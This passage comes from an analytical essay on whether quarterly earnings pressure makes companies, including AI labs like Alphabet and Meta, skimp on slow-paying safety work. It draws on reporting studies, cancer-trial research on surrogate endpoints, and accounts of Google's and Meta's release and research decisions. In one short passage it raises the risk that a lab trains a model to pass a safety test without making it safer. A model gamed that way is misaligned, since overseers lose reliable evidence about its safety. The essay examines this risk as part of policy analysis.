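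Britain offers a more recent test, as it required quarterly statements from 2007 until 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (2021), found no material effect on investment. Once the statements became voluntary, only about 9% of companies stopped publishing them. Opponents of the SEC's proposal emphasize this result, but the British statements were much less detailed than a 10-Q. Companies only had to describe their financial position in general terms, and many gave no sales or profit figures, so their statements can't have put much pressure on managers to improve quarterly profits.

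Two other studies disagree with each other:

- Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) studied European companies that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports. These companies did more to flatter their profits, by cutting optional spending and by producing more goods than they needed. (Overproduction spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units, so each sale looks more profitable.)
- Kajüter and colleagues (2019) used a rule in Singapore that required quarterly reports only from companies above a certain market value. Comparing companies on either side of the line, they found no sign of short-sighted investment. Quarterly reporting did reduce the value of small companies by about 5%, but Alquist and Lewis point out that this partly reflects the cost of producing the reports.

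The SEC calls the evidence on corporate decisions mixed, which seems fair. I would give the most weight to the Singapore evidence for its design and to Kraft and colleagues for the fullness of the reports involved, but their findings point in opposite directions.

Less frequent reporting might even make companies discount the future more steeply, because investors who know less about a company want a higher return for holding its shares. Fu and colleagues (2012) studied American companies between 1951 and 1973 and found that those reporting more often had a lower cost of equity, the return that shareholders require. Alquist and Lewis calculate that if the proposal raised the cost of equity by 0.05 percentage points, shareholders would lose between $94 billion and $177 billion. The SEC estimates the proposal's net benefits at about $2 billion over ten years.

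Alquist and Lewis wrote for the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, and they assumed the 0.05-point change rather than measuring it. A change of that size would hardly matter for safety spending, because it would lower today's value of a benefit 20 years away by about 1%.

### Listed and private companies

Another approach is to compare listed companies with private ones, which have no share price to worry about. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing: A Puzzle?*, matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets and responded more than three times as strongly when their investment opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to profit news, as Stein's model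 would predict.

The study matches companies by size, and most private companies are small. It therefore mainly compares small private companies with small listed ones, and neither group is much like a frontier lab.

Feldman and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite result in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*. Using American corporate tax returns, which cover a much more representative set of companies, they found that listed companies invested more than similar private ones, especially in research. Being listed gives a company easier access to money, which can outweigh any pressure to show quick profits. So a private lab doesn't necessarily take a longer view than a listed one.

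### Where is the damage?

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that if short-termism were a serious problem, we would have seen the results by now. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Kaplan notes that critics were already complaining about short-termism around 1980. A company that neglects investment can look healthy for a few years, but its profits should eventually suffer. Yet more than 35 years after those complaints, American corporate profits were near record highs as a share of the economy.

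Kaplan also argues that if listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, venture capital funds should be able to take them on and earn outstanding returns. But funds started since about 2000 had roughly matched the stock market. Share prices were also high compared with current profits, which is hard to explain if investors care only about the next few quarters.

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). American companies' research spending has been rising. Their spending on buildings and equipment has been weaker, but the same happened in other rich countries, including ones where stock markets have less influence. The most valuable American companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are known for investing heavily in the future, and shareholders have rewarded them for it. Roe accepts that some listed companies may cut too much,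 but argues that if one drops a good project, another company or a private investor can pick it up, so the economy may lose little.

Some of these arguments have decent replies. High profits don't show that companies invested enough, because profits could have been higher still, or weak competition could have propped them up. The loss in Terry's model is too small to see in national figures, since growth routinely changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next. Venture funds are an odd measure of patience, because they last about ten years and so wouldn't back a project that takes twenty.

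I think Kaplan and Roe are right that short-termism has not severely damaged the American economy. Their evidence is much weaker on whether companies cut particular kinds of spending, and AI safety spending is so small that halving it would not be noticeable in the national accounts.

Roe's point about other companies stepping in also applies poorly to safety. When a drug company abandons a promising compound, a rival can often develop something similar, but outsiders can't make up for a lab's inadequate testing of its unreleased model unless the lab gives them access.

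On the other hand, Roe also argues that people often blame short-termism for what is really selfishness, and this applies directly to AI labs. A company that pollutes may take a long view of its own profits and still not pay for the damage. This is the externality problem again, and half-year reports wouldn't fix it.

### The response to the proposal

Almost everyone who wrote to the SEC opposed the change. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, classified 11,997 letters received by 9 July and found about 97% opposed. Nearly 60,000 people had also sent form letters, all opposing it. By August the total had passed 200,000, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026).

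Campaigns produced many of these letters, and people who are happy with a proposal rarely write in, so the 97% isn't a good guide to what investors in general think. Opposition to moving to half-yearly reports was lower, at 62%, in a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. By contrast, when the stock exchange Nasdaq surveyed 183 listed companies in 2019, 75% thought that they or their investors would benefit from the change.

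One objection is that half-yearly reports could make short-termism worse. In its *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors predicts that investors would watch short-term price movements more closely, because they would have to guess how a company was doing. Arif and De George (2020) offer some support for this by showing that investors who lack news about a company look for it elsewhere. They found that when companies report half-yearly, their share prices react almost twice as strongly to profit announcements by leading American firms in the periods between their own reports.

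The Investment Adviser Association, whose members manage more than $57 trillion, disputes the idea that quarterly reports mainly serve short-term traders, because long-term investors also need to monitor a company's debts, management and risks. It would rather shorten the quarterly report. Ordinary investors worry more about fairness. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) argues that executives would have six months instead of three to trade on what they know, and that managers would choose the schedule without a shareholder vote.

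Four accounting professors at the Wharton business school, Paul Fischer, Richard Lambert, Catherine Schrand and Christina Zhu, also think the SEC overstates the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understates the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). The SEC itself relies on Lambert's work to explain how better disclosure lowers the cost of capital.

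The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, replied that many critics had misunderstood the proposal, which only gives companies a choice. He gave the example of a biotech company that has no revenue to report while it waits years for a regulator's decision. But many critics object to the choice itself. About 70% of respondents to the CFA Institute's survey opposed letting companies pick their own schedule, and only 32% expected companies to keep filing quarterly if they didn't have to.

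The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026. The three sitting commissioners are all Republicans and appear to have the votes to pass it, and half-yearly reporting could begin as soon as 2027, according to the CFA Institute.

Even then, the quarterly routine might not change much. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to keep publishing quarterly results in press releases. Larger companies already issue one with more than 90% of their reports. Alquist and Lewis argue that the pressure on managers comes from these announcements and from analysts' forecasts, not from the 10-Q. In a survey described on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85% of investors said that managers' pay and incentives matter significantly more for long-term decisions than how often companies report. This fits evidence that companies invest less when executives' shares are about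 to vest.

### From research budgets to safety budgets

None of these studies measures spending on AI safety. They mostly measure spending on factories, equipment and research, which companies pay for because they expect to earn more later. A precaution against disaster is different because its benefit is that the disaster doesn't happen.

Safety work is easy to cut for the same reasons research is. Spending on it lowers profits immediately, and a manager can reduce it without closing a factory or breaking a contract. The executives in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's survey were also willing to cut maintenance, which is a kind of precaution.

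The closest study I know of, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017), compared workplace injury rates at American companies with how close their profits came to analysts' forecasts. Companies that met or just beat the forecast had injury rates roughly a tenth higher than those that missed it or beat it comfortably. They also had heavier employee workloads and unusually low optional spending. Their managers seem to have risked employees' safety to reach a profit target.

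The link was weaker where injury claims had more effect on a company's insurance premiums, so even managers under pressure to meet a forecast seem to take more care when the company pays for the harm. Injuries happen every year, so a company soon sees the consequences of cutting safety too much, and insurers have enough data to set premiums. An AI lab that cuts its work on preventing rare catastrophes, however, may see no consequences for years, and most of the losses would fall on people outside the company.

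The studies of profit forecasts also cover companies with steady profits that analysts try to predict to the cent. That description fits Alphabet and Meta but not a loss-making lab.

If a listed lab switched to half-yearly reports, a gradual increase in danger could go unreported for three months longer. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, requires most companies to report material changes in their risks, as well as legal proceedings. Investors seem to read these updates, since share prices tend to fall when companies add new risks. The lab would still have to announce certain major events promptly.

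## Cancer drug trials: a measured shortfall in slow research

Researchers studying quarterly reporting could not observe how long a company expected to wait for a project to pay off, but in cancer research part of that wait is observable. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, that patients who take it live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year, but if most would live another ten years, the company may wait well over a decade before it can sell the drug.

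*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) used this difference to test whether companies neglect slow research. The study is probably the closest measured parallel to safety work whose returns come late. Budish, Roin and Williams found that companies avoid slow trials more than public funders do, but they can't tell from their data whether impatience is the reason, because patents could produce the same pattern.

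### How survival sets the wait

Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much the wait for results can vary. One tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread. It followed the typical patient for about 13 months and took three years in total. The other tested a treatment for cancer that hadn't spread. It followed the typical patient for nine years and took 18 years in total. A biotech company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

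To see whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues used the institute's registry of trials from 1973 to 2011, which lists the kinds of patients each trial accepts. They divided patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread, then compared the number of trials open to each group with the share of its patients who survived five years.

| Stage of cancer | Five-year survival | Trials, 1973–2011 |
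|---|---|---|
| Returned after treatment | Poor | 17,679 |
| Spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The association was just as strong after adjusting for the number of patients, and it also appeared when comparing different stages of the same cancer.

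This alone doesn't prove much. Early cancers might be harder to treat, or there might be less demand for drugs against them. Society also prefers quick results, other things being equal, so even an ideal research programme would lean towards shorter trials.

### Where companies don't have to wait

The FDA has long accepted blood-cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works against leukaemias and lymphomas. Doctors call these surrogate endpoints, early measures that stand in for the outcome patients care about. In the sample of approved drugs, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers.

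If difficult science or weak demand explained the shortage of trials for patients with long survival, blood cancers should show the same shortage. They don't. Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials didn't fall as survival rose. (The 112% includes publicly funded trials, although Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes it as private investment.)

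In groups where patients die quickly, and an early measure saves little time, Budish and colleagues found about as many trials for blood cancers as for other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should attract extra trials in these groups too. This is good evidence that a shorter wait brings in more research, though it comes from a single family of diseases.

The extra research also seems to have helped patients. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers that started with the same survival rate. If the others had improved as much, their five-year survival rate would have been about 13 percentage points higher on average, adding roughly one year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that adds up to about 890,000 lost years of life. If each year is valued at $100,000, the loss is $89 billion, with a very wide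 margin of error ($7 billion to $172 billion).

This is an estimate of the loss from long waits, and at most part of that loss comes from short-termism. Even a perfectly patient company would run more trials if each one took less time.

### Public and private trials

Budish and colleagues compared companies with public funders to find out whether companies dislike waiting more than society does. For every ten-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9% and the number of private trials by about 13%. So roughly a third of the private decline is in excess of the public decline. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all of them had public funding.

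Public funders' choices are an imperfect measure of what society should want. These funders may choose slow trials because companies neglect them, in which case the comparison is still evidence of a shortfall but doesn't measure its size accurately. They also often test new uses for existing drugs, which limits how far their choices can differ from those of companies. The registry lists the sponsor for only about half the trials.

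Cancer prevention fits the same pattern. The FDA had approved only six drugs or vaccines for preventing cancer, and each approval relied on either an early measure or a publicly funded trial. For example, the makers of cervical cancer vaccines could show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting decades to see whether they prevented the cancer itself.

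### Impatience or patents?

One possible cause is short-termism, which Budish and colleagues represent as a discount rate higher than society's. The other is the patent system. An American patent lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and drug companies file before trials begin because a rival might otherwise file first. An 18-year trial would therefore leave only two years of the patent. American law can make up for some of this loss by extending a drug's patent by up to five years. It also separately protects new drugs from cheap copies for a fixed period after approval, such as five years for a new kind of molecule and 12 for a biologic drug.

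Their basic model leaves out these extra protections and assumes that a company counts only the profits it will earn while the patent lasts, although society benefits for as long as the drug is useful. The next table applies the model to made-up numbers. Society values each year of a drug's use 5% less than the year before, and an impatient company takes off a further 5%. The percentages show the share of the drug's useful life, after discounting, that the company takes into account.

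| | Three-year wait | 15-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Patient company, permanent patent | 100% | 100% |
| Patient company, 20-year patent | 58% | 23% |
| Impatient company, permanent patent | 44% | 24% |
| Impatient company, 20-year patent | 36% | 10% |

Either cause alone makes the slower drug much less attractive to the company than it is to society, and together they widen the gap. Counting trials can't separate their effects, but a change in the law might. If patents ran from the day a drug was approved, any remaining bias against slow research would have to come from something other than patent timing.

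In a follow-up paper, *Patents and Research Investments*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) calculated that an extra year of patent protection would raise research spending by 7% to 24% if patents were the only reason that shorter trials attract investment. They call this assumption very strong. They also point out that studies of changes in patent law mostly found no effect on research, although many of those changes took place in countries too small to matter much to a global industry.

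Gaessler and Wagner (2019) provide better evidence on patents in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*. They followed 920 possible drugs whose patents faced a legal challenge at the European Patent Office. A company that loses its patent can often expect fewer years without competition, though it keeps some protection because competitors can't rely on its trial data for a fixed period after approval.

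Companies probably defend their most promising drugs hardest, which would distort a simple comparison of drugs that kept their patents with drugs that lost them. Gaessler and Wagner avoided this problem by using differences in who hears the challenge. The examiner who granted a patent sometimes takes part, which makes the patent more likely to survive for reasons unrelated to the drug. They found that losing a year of protection lowered the chance of approval by about 3.5%, against an average chance of 30.5%. Most companies that gave up on a drug did so soon after losing the patent.

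Patents therefore explain at least some of the neglect, and even a company with endless patience would respond to them. Subtracting the 3.5% from the 7% to 24% would not give the share due to short-termism, because one figure covers drugs already in development and the other covers the total amount of research.

*How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Elia Ferracuti, Kevin Standridge and Rahul Vashishtha, provides evidence on investor pressure. Activist hedge funds press a company's managers for changes, and their investment horizon averages about two years. In the five years after a campaign, the targeted companies published 14% to 20% fewer scientific papers than similar companies. The drug companies among them worked on as many drugs as before, but fewer were new and more were close relatives of existing ones.

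This looks more like short-termism and is unrelated to patent length. But published science also helps a company's competitors, so an investor planning to hold the shares for 30 years might cut it too.

More recent studies of cancer trials don't settle the question. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* (2022) found that industry funded 75% of these trials and that two-thirds of all the trials were in palliative care, which fits the earlier pattern but doesn't explain it. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) claims to contradict Budish and colleagues. In the world's poorest countries, companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancers, most of which have high survival rates even at a fairly advanced stage. But these cancers are also very common, and Budish and colleagues adjusted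 for the number of patients.

### When early measures mislead

*Food and Drug Administration approvals in phase 3 Cancer clinical trials* (2021) found that 70% of the late-stage trials behind the FDA approvals it examined used an early measure as their main test of success.

Some substitute measures work very well. Blood pressure reliably indicates the risk of a stroke, so companies can test a drug without waiting for patients to have one. But a measure that works for one disease can fail for another. For example, the time before a tumour starts growing again predicts survival in advanced bowel cancer but not in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress. In 2021 the FDA approved an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, because it cleared a protein from the brain, even though several large trials had shown that clearing the protein didn't reliably slow the disease. Three of the FDA's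 advisers resigned, and the drug later left the market.

These failures may be common. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) cites a review of cancer drugs approved on the basis of early measures, in which only 14% later proved to lengthen patients' lives. It also cites evidence that early measures save relatively little time. One possible reason is that companies change which patients they test. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2017) suggests that companies give up some speed for a larger initial market.

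Company-funded trials also report suspiciously good results on early measures. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) compared company-funded drug trials with nonprofit-funded ones. In company trials, the odds of a favourable result on early measures were 4.1 times as high with the tested treatment as with the alternative, compared with 1.7 times in nonprofit trials. On outcomes that patients notice, such as survival, the source of funding made no difference.

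Rewarding managers for measured progress inside a company can also lead to poor decisions. Many drug companies pay managers partly for moving drugs to the next stage of testing. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, found that the share of companies with research-based pay rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. After a company introduced such targets, its managers advanced more of its own drugs, including less promising ones. The harm occurred in the second of the three stages of human trials, where research teams know much more than their superiors about a drug's chances.

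### What carries over to AI safety

A lab working on ways to control AI models far more capable than today's may not know for years whether the work has succeeded. If experts agreed on a test that predicted how those models would behave, the lab could show results within months, and customers, insurers or regulators could reward it. The test would also show whether the work was any good, which a figure for safety spending does not.

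Finding such a test would be hard. Researchers trust blood pressure because many trials let them compare a drug's effect on blood pressure with its effect on strokes. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes. Researchers could check a test against smaller AI failures, but it might not predict the rare and severe ones. Even in medicine the process is slow. An effort to get bone density accepted as an early measure for osteoporosis drugs began in 2013 and succeeded only in December 2025, although the Institute for Progress notes that most of the evidence already existed.

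A lab could also train its model to pass the test without making it safer, which a drug company can't do with a tumour. Managers whose bonuses depended on passing would have the same temptation as the managers in Da Rin and colleagues' study. When follow-up trials contradict an early measure that had supported provisional approvals, the FDA stops accepting it for that purpose, according to its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. That rule is sensible for cancer drugs, but a test for catastrophic risk might not be proved wrong until a catastrophe happens.

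The rewards also differ. A drug company that waits ten years may end up with a drug that patients will pay for and rivals can't copy. Research on preventing an AI catastrophe often has no obvious buyer, and other labs can use the findings once they are public. Budish and colleagues give a medical example: no company would pay for a trial of whether a certain kind of exercise prevents heart disease, even a short one, because it couldn't charge people for exercising. So we can't assume that labs would respond to a good early measure as strongly as drug companies did, except perhaps for safety work that customers value or that protects the lab's own business.

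Public money could help whether labs neglect slow safety research because they are impatient or because most of the benefit goes to other people. Many heart drugs are tested by their effect on blood pressure and cholesterol, early measures that came from the Framingham Heart Study, which the American government funded for decades. A single company had little reason to pay for the study, since its competitors would have benefited just as much. Budish and colleagues also find, in their model, that research subsidies should be larger for projects with longer waits. For AI, that would mean directing public grants to the slowest safety research.

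## Alphabet and Meta: earnings pressure at founder-controlled companies

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta publish results every quarter like other listed American companies. But their founders hold most of the votes, so unhappy shareholders can do little except sell their shares. If pressure from investors makes AI developers hurry, these two companies should be hurrying less than most.

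Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, told Fortune that short-term profits drive AI research for the owners of the companies doing it. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders are the owners with the power to decide.

### How the founders keep control

Both companies have dual-class shares, which means that some shares carry more votes than others. Meta's Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of the company, mostly in Class B. If all of it were Class B, and nobody else had any, Zuckerberg's share of the votes would be

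10 × 13.4 ÷ (10 × 13.4 + 86.6) = 61%

*Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) gives the actual figure as 60.6%. By the same formula, a founder keeps a majority of the votes until their stake falls below one eleventh, or about 9%. Meta could have sold roughly $700 billion of new shares before Zuckerberg's stake fell that low.

In October 2026 Meta announced a third class of shares, Class C, with no votes. Every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they already own, and Meta can sell more of them to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his new shares right away, which would reduce his stake to about 12% without reducing his votes. To sell the rest, he must give up an equal number of voting shares. Barrett (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta’s board to stay in California* that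 the deal also depends on Zuckerberg staying for eight years.

Before Google's stock market listing in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors that its share structure would help the company take a long view. Google has had non-voting shares since 2014. Page and Brin held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025.

### Does founder control lengthen horizons?

Some evidence supports Page and Brin's argument. *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) found that dual-class companies faced less short-term market pressure and had better growth prospects than similar single-class companies. But founders planning slow projects may be the ones who insist on extra votes in the first place.

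The benefit seems to fade as companies age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from the time they listed. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, but the premium disappeared within roughly six to nine years. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) reports a similar pattern in performance. Young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as their single-class peers, while mature ones fell behind in profit margins, innovation and output per worker.

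A likely reason is that a founder's ideas go out of date while the founder keeps the same voting power. The founder may also own less and less of the company, and so lose less from a bad decision. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that dual-class companies were worth less the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits. Meta's Class C shares will allow that gap to widen.

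Google has been listed for 22 years and Meta for 14, so on these averages any advantage should have disappeared long ago. But both have done far better than the average, and the studies mostly measure what companies are worth to shareholders. Shareholders might also value a company less if its founder spent heavily on protecting outsiders from AI.

### Google's release decisions

Google had capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept them from the public. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

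On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a rival to ChatGPT. An advertisement showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and when Reuters pointed this out two days later, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, or about $100 billion in market value. The fall gave Google a reason to slow down if investors disliked the carelessness, but a reason to speed up if they feared it was losing to Microsoft, which had shown an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later.

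Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees testing Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled her team's assessment that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had reported the risks to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

Two years later, in March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without the usual model card, which describes a model and the results of its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google answered that this release too was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the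 model became generally available.

The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. It was six pages long, and critics complained that it gave too little detail to judge the tests. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks.

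Since January 2026, a California law has given companies less choice about this. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on a new frontier model no later than the day they release it.

A late model card is weak evidence of underspending, because Google may have done the tests on time and been slow to write them up. Writing a few more pages costs a company of this size almost nothing, so concern for quarterly profits can't explain the delay. Architecture and Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* blames competition, which pushes companies to release models before slow safety procedures are finished. That fits the order of events better. The arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 can explain why Google became less cautious, but quarterly reporting and the founders' voting control can't, because both were in place before and after that date.

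Investors may still have passed the pressure on. A rival's chatbot threatened Google's search revenue, and the fall in February 2023 showed managers how much shareholders worried about that. But Brin didn't seem to need persuading. In a memo to staff in February 2025, reported by The New York Times, Brin wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working 60 hours a week. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.)

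### Meta's research groups

Newsio's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (2025), a repost of a May 2025 CNBC report, describes how Meta, Google and OpenAI once gave researchers generous staff and computing power and let them publish their breakthroughs. The experts CNBC interviewed said products now came first.

*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift, in which companies merge research teams into product teams and keep more findings to themselves. Its review of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability found that company researchers increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias, got less attention. Work before release also improves the product most directly. Published papers are an imperfect guide, since a company that stops publishing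 may still be doing the research.

Meta's own changes came in several steps:

- In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group.
- In June 2025, after a disappointing reception for its Llama 4 models, it paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI. It hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.
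- In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from that division. The cuts affected FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory, and spared the new team building its most advanced models.
- In November 2025 Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and a critic of the industry's focus on language models, announced plans to leave and start a company.

Meta has clearly moved money and people from open-ended research to products, as we would expect from short-termism. But its profits were strong in early 2025, and Llama 4 had just fallen behind rival models, so earnings pressure is a poor explanation for the timing. FAIR was also mostly a general research laboratory, so its decline is stronger evidence about Meta's patience with basic science than about its safety budget.

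Meta's main public commitment on severe risks is its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promises not to release a model that could make a catastrophe of these kinds significantly easier until safeguards have lowered the risk, and to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. Meta itself decides whether a model has reached either level. Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused to in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the law.

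### What investors made of the spending in 2026

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, which for these companies are now mostly data centres and chips. The table gives results for the third quarter of 2026, except that Amazon's spending figure is its plan for the full year.

| Company | Capital spending in the quarter | Plan for 2026 | Share price after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
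| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $200 billion | Fell more than 12% the next day, its worst day on record |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | Rose about 4% that evening, then ended the next day slightly lower |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Rose more than 5% that evening, but was down 3% early the next day |
| Amazon | – | About $220 billion | Fell about 7% that evening, but only 1.4% by the end of the next day |

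Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports the plans and evening share-price moves for Microsoft and Amazon, and Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, gives Meta's. The evening prices were a poor guide to what followed. Meta's gain was gone by the morning, when Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, blamed the higher spending forecast. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026) reports that Microsoft edged lower despite strong results. Amazon did slightly better than the market as a whole, which dropped 1.8% that day, according to AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026).

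Alphabet's fall had causes other than its spending on the future. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) notes that search revenue grew by 12% when analysts had expected 15%, and that some investors feared AI was hurting the business. Alphabet had only confirmed its spending plan for the year, so the plan was hardly news.

The way Alphabet pays for the plan may have mattered more. Its cash flow after equipment spending was negative $9.1 billion for the quarter, and in June it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. Thoelcke (2026) argues in *Why Microsoft Was Rewarded for Spending Less on AI* that investors now favour companies that pay for AI with their own cash over those that borrow or sell shares. Microsoft did have $18.6 billion of cash left after its spending. But it spent less than forecast mainly because suppliers delivered late, so its case is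 weak evidence that investors like restraint.

Investors' reactions to Meta's earlier results varied. Its shares fell by about 11% in April 2024 and again in October 2025, both times after it raised its spending plans. They then rose by about 10% in January 2026, when Meta said it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year, far more than it had ever spent. This time, revenue was growing fast enough to reassure investors.

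Technology companies' expected spending and long-term commitments are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors care only about the next quarter. Gerut reports that analysts expected these companies to spend $790 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031.

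Some of the returns come fairly soon, however, because a company can rent out a new data centre as soon as it is running. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon's managers had already warned that even $220 billion wouldn't buy enough capacity to meet the year's demand. Microsoft had $677 billion of future revenue under contract. Even investors who wanted their money back within three or four years might be willing to pay for much of this construction.

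### Do investors reward only capability?

Spending on data centres soon shows up in cloud revenue, which investors watch. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48% in a year, and Google's more than doubled. Investors have no comparable measure of safety work, so they couldn't reward it through the share price even if they wanted to.

Share prices do react to failures that everyone can see, as they did to the Bard advertisement. In February 2024, Google had to stop its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it produced absurd ones, such as racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% the following Monday. Such falls give managers a reason to check for embarrassing mistakes, which appear within days of a release, but hardly any reason to study dangers that may be ten years away.

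It is impossible to tell whether investors cared about the missing model card, because Nolan and Kahn's article came out on 9 April 2025, the day President Trump paused most of his new tariffs and the American stock market rose by 9.5%.

In an older case of expensive safety work, Zuckerberg told investors in November 2017 that Facebook would spend so much on security, including removing harmful content, that its profits would suffer. In July 2018 the company warned of slower growth and higher costs, partly for this work, and its shares fell by 19% in a day. Most of the fall was probably due to the growth forecast. Zuckerberg kept the programme, which might have been harder for a chief executive without a majority of the votes. But the spending followed a public scandal and was a response to harm that had already happened.

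### Would the founders hurry without investors?

Zuckerberg, Page and Brin rush even though investors can't outvote them. This rules out investors as the reason only if votes are the main way investors influence a company.

Meta's experience suggests that founder-controlled companies aren't immune to earnings pressure. In October 2022 its shares fell by about a quarter in one day, as investors objected to its spending on virtual reality and AI. Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes and could have ignored them, but two weeks later he cut 11,000 jobs. By February 2023 Meta had lowered the upper limit of its planned capital spending for the year from $39 billion to $33 billion. The shares then rose by 23% in a day.

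A controlling founder has several reasons to care about the share price. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares, and Meta gave its staff $21 billion worth in the first nine months of 2026. If the price drops, the same number of shares does less to keep employees. Zuckerberg also has charitable pledges to meet in Meta stock and wanted to be ready for a possible California wealth tax.

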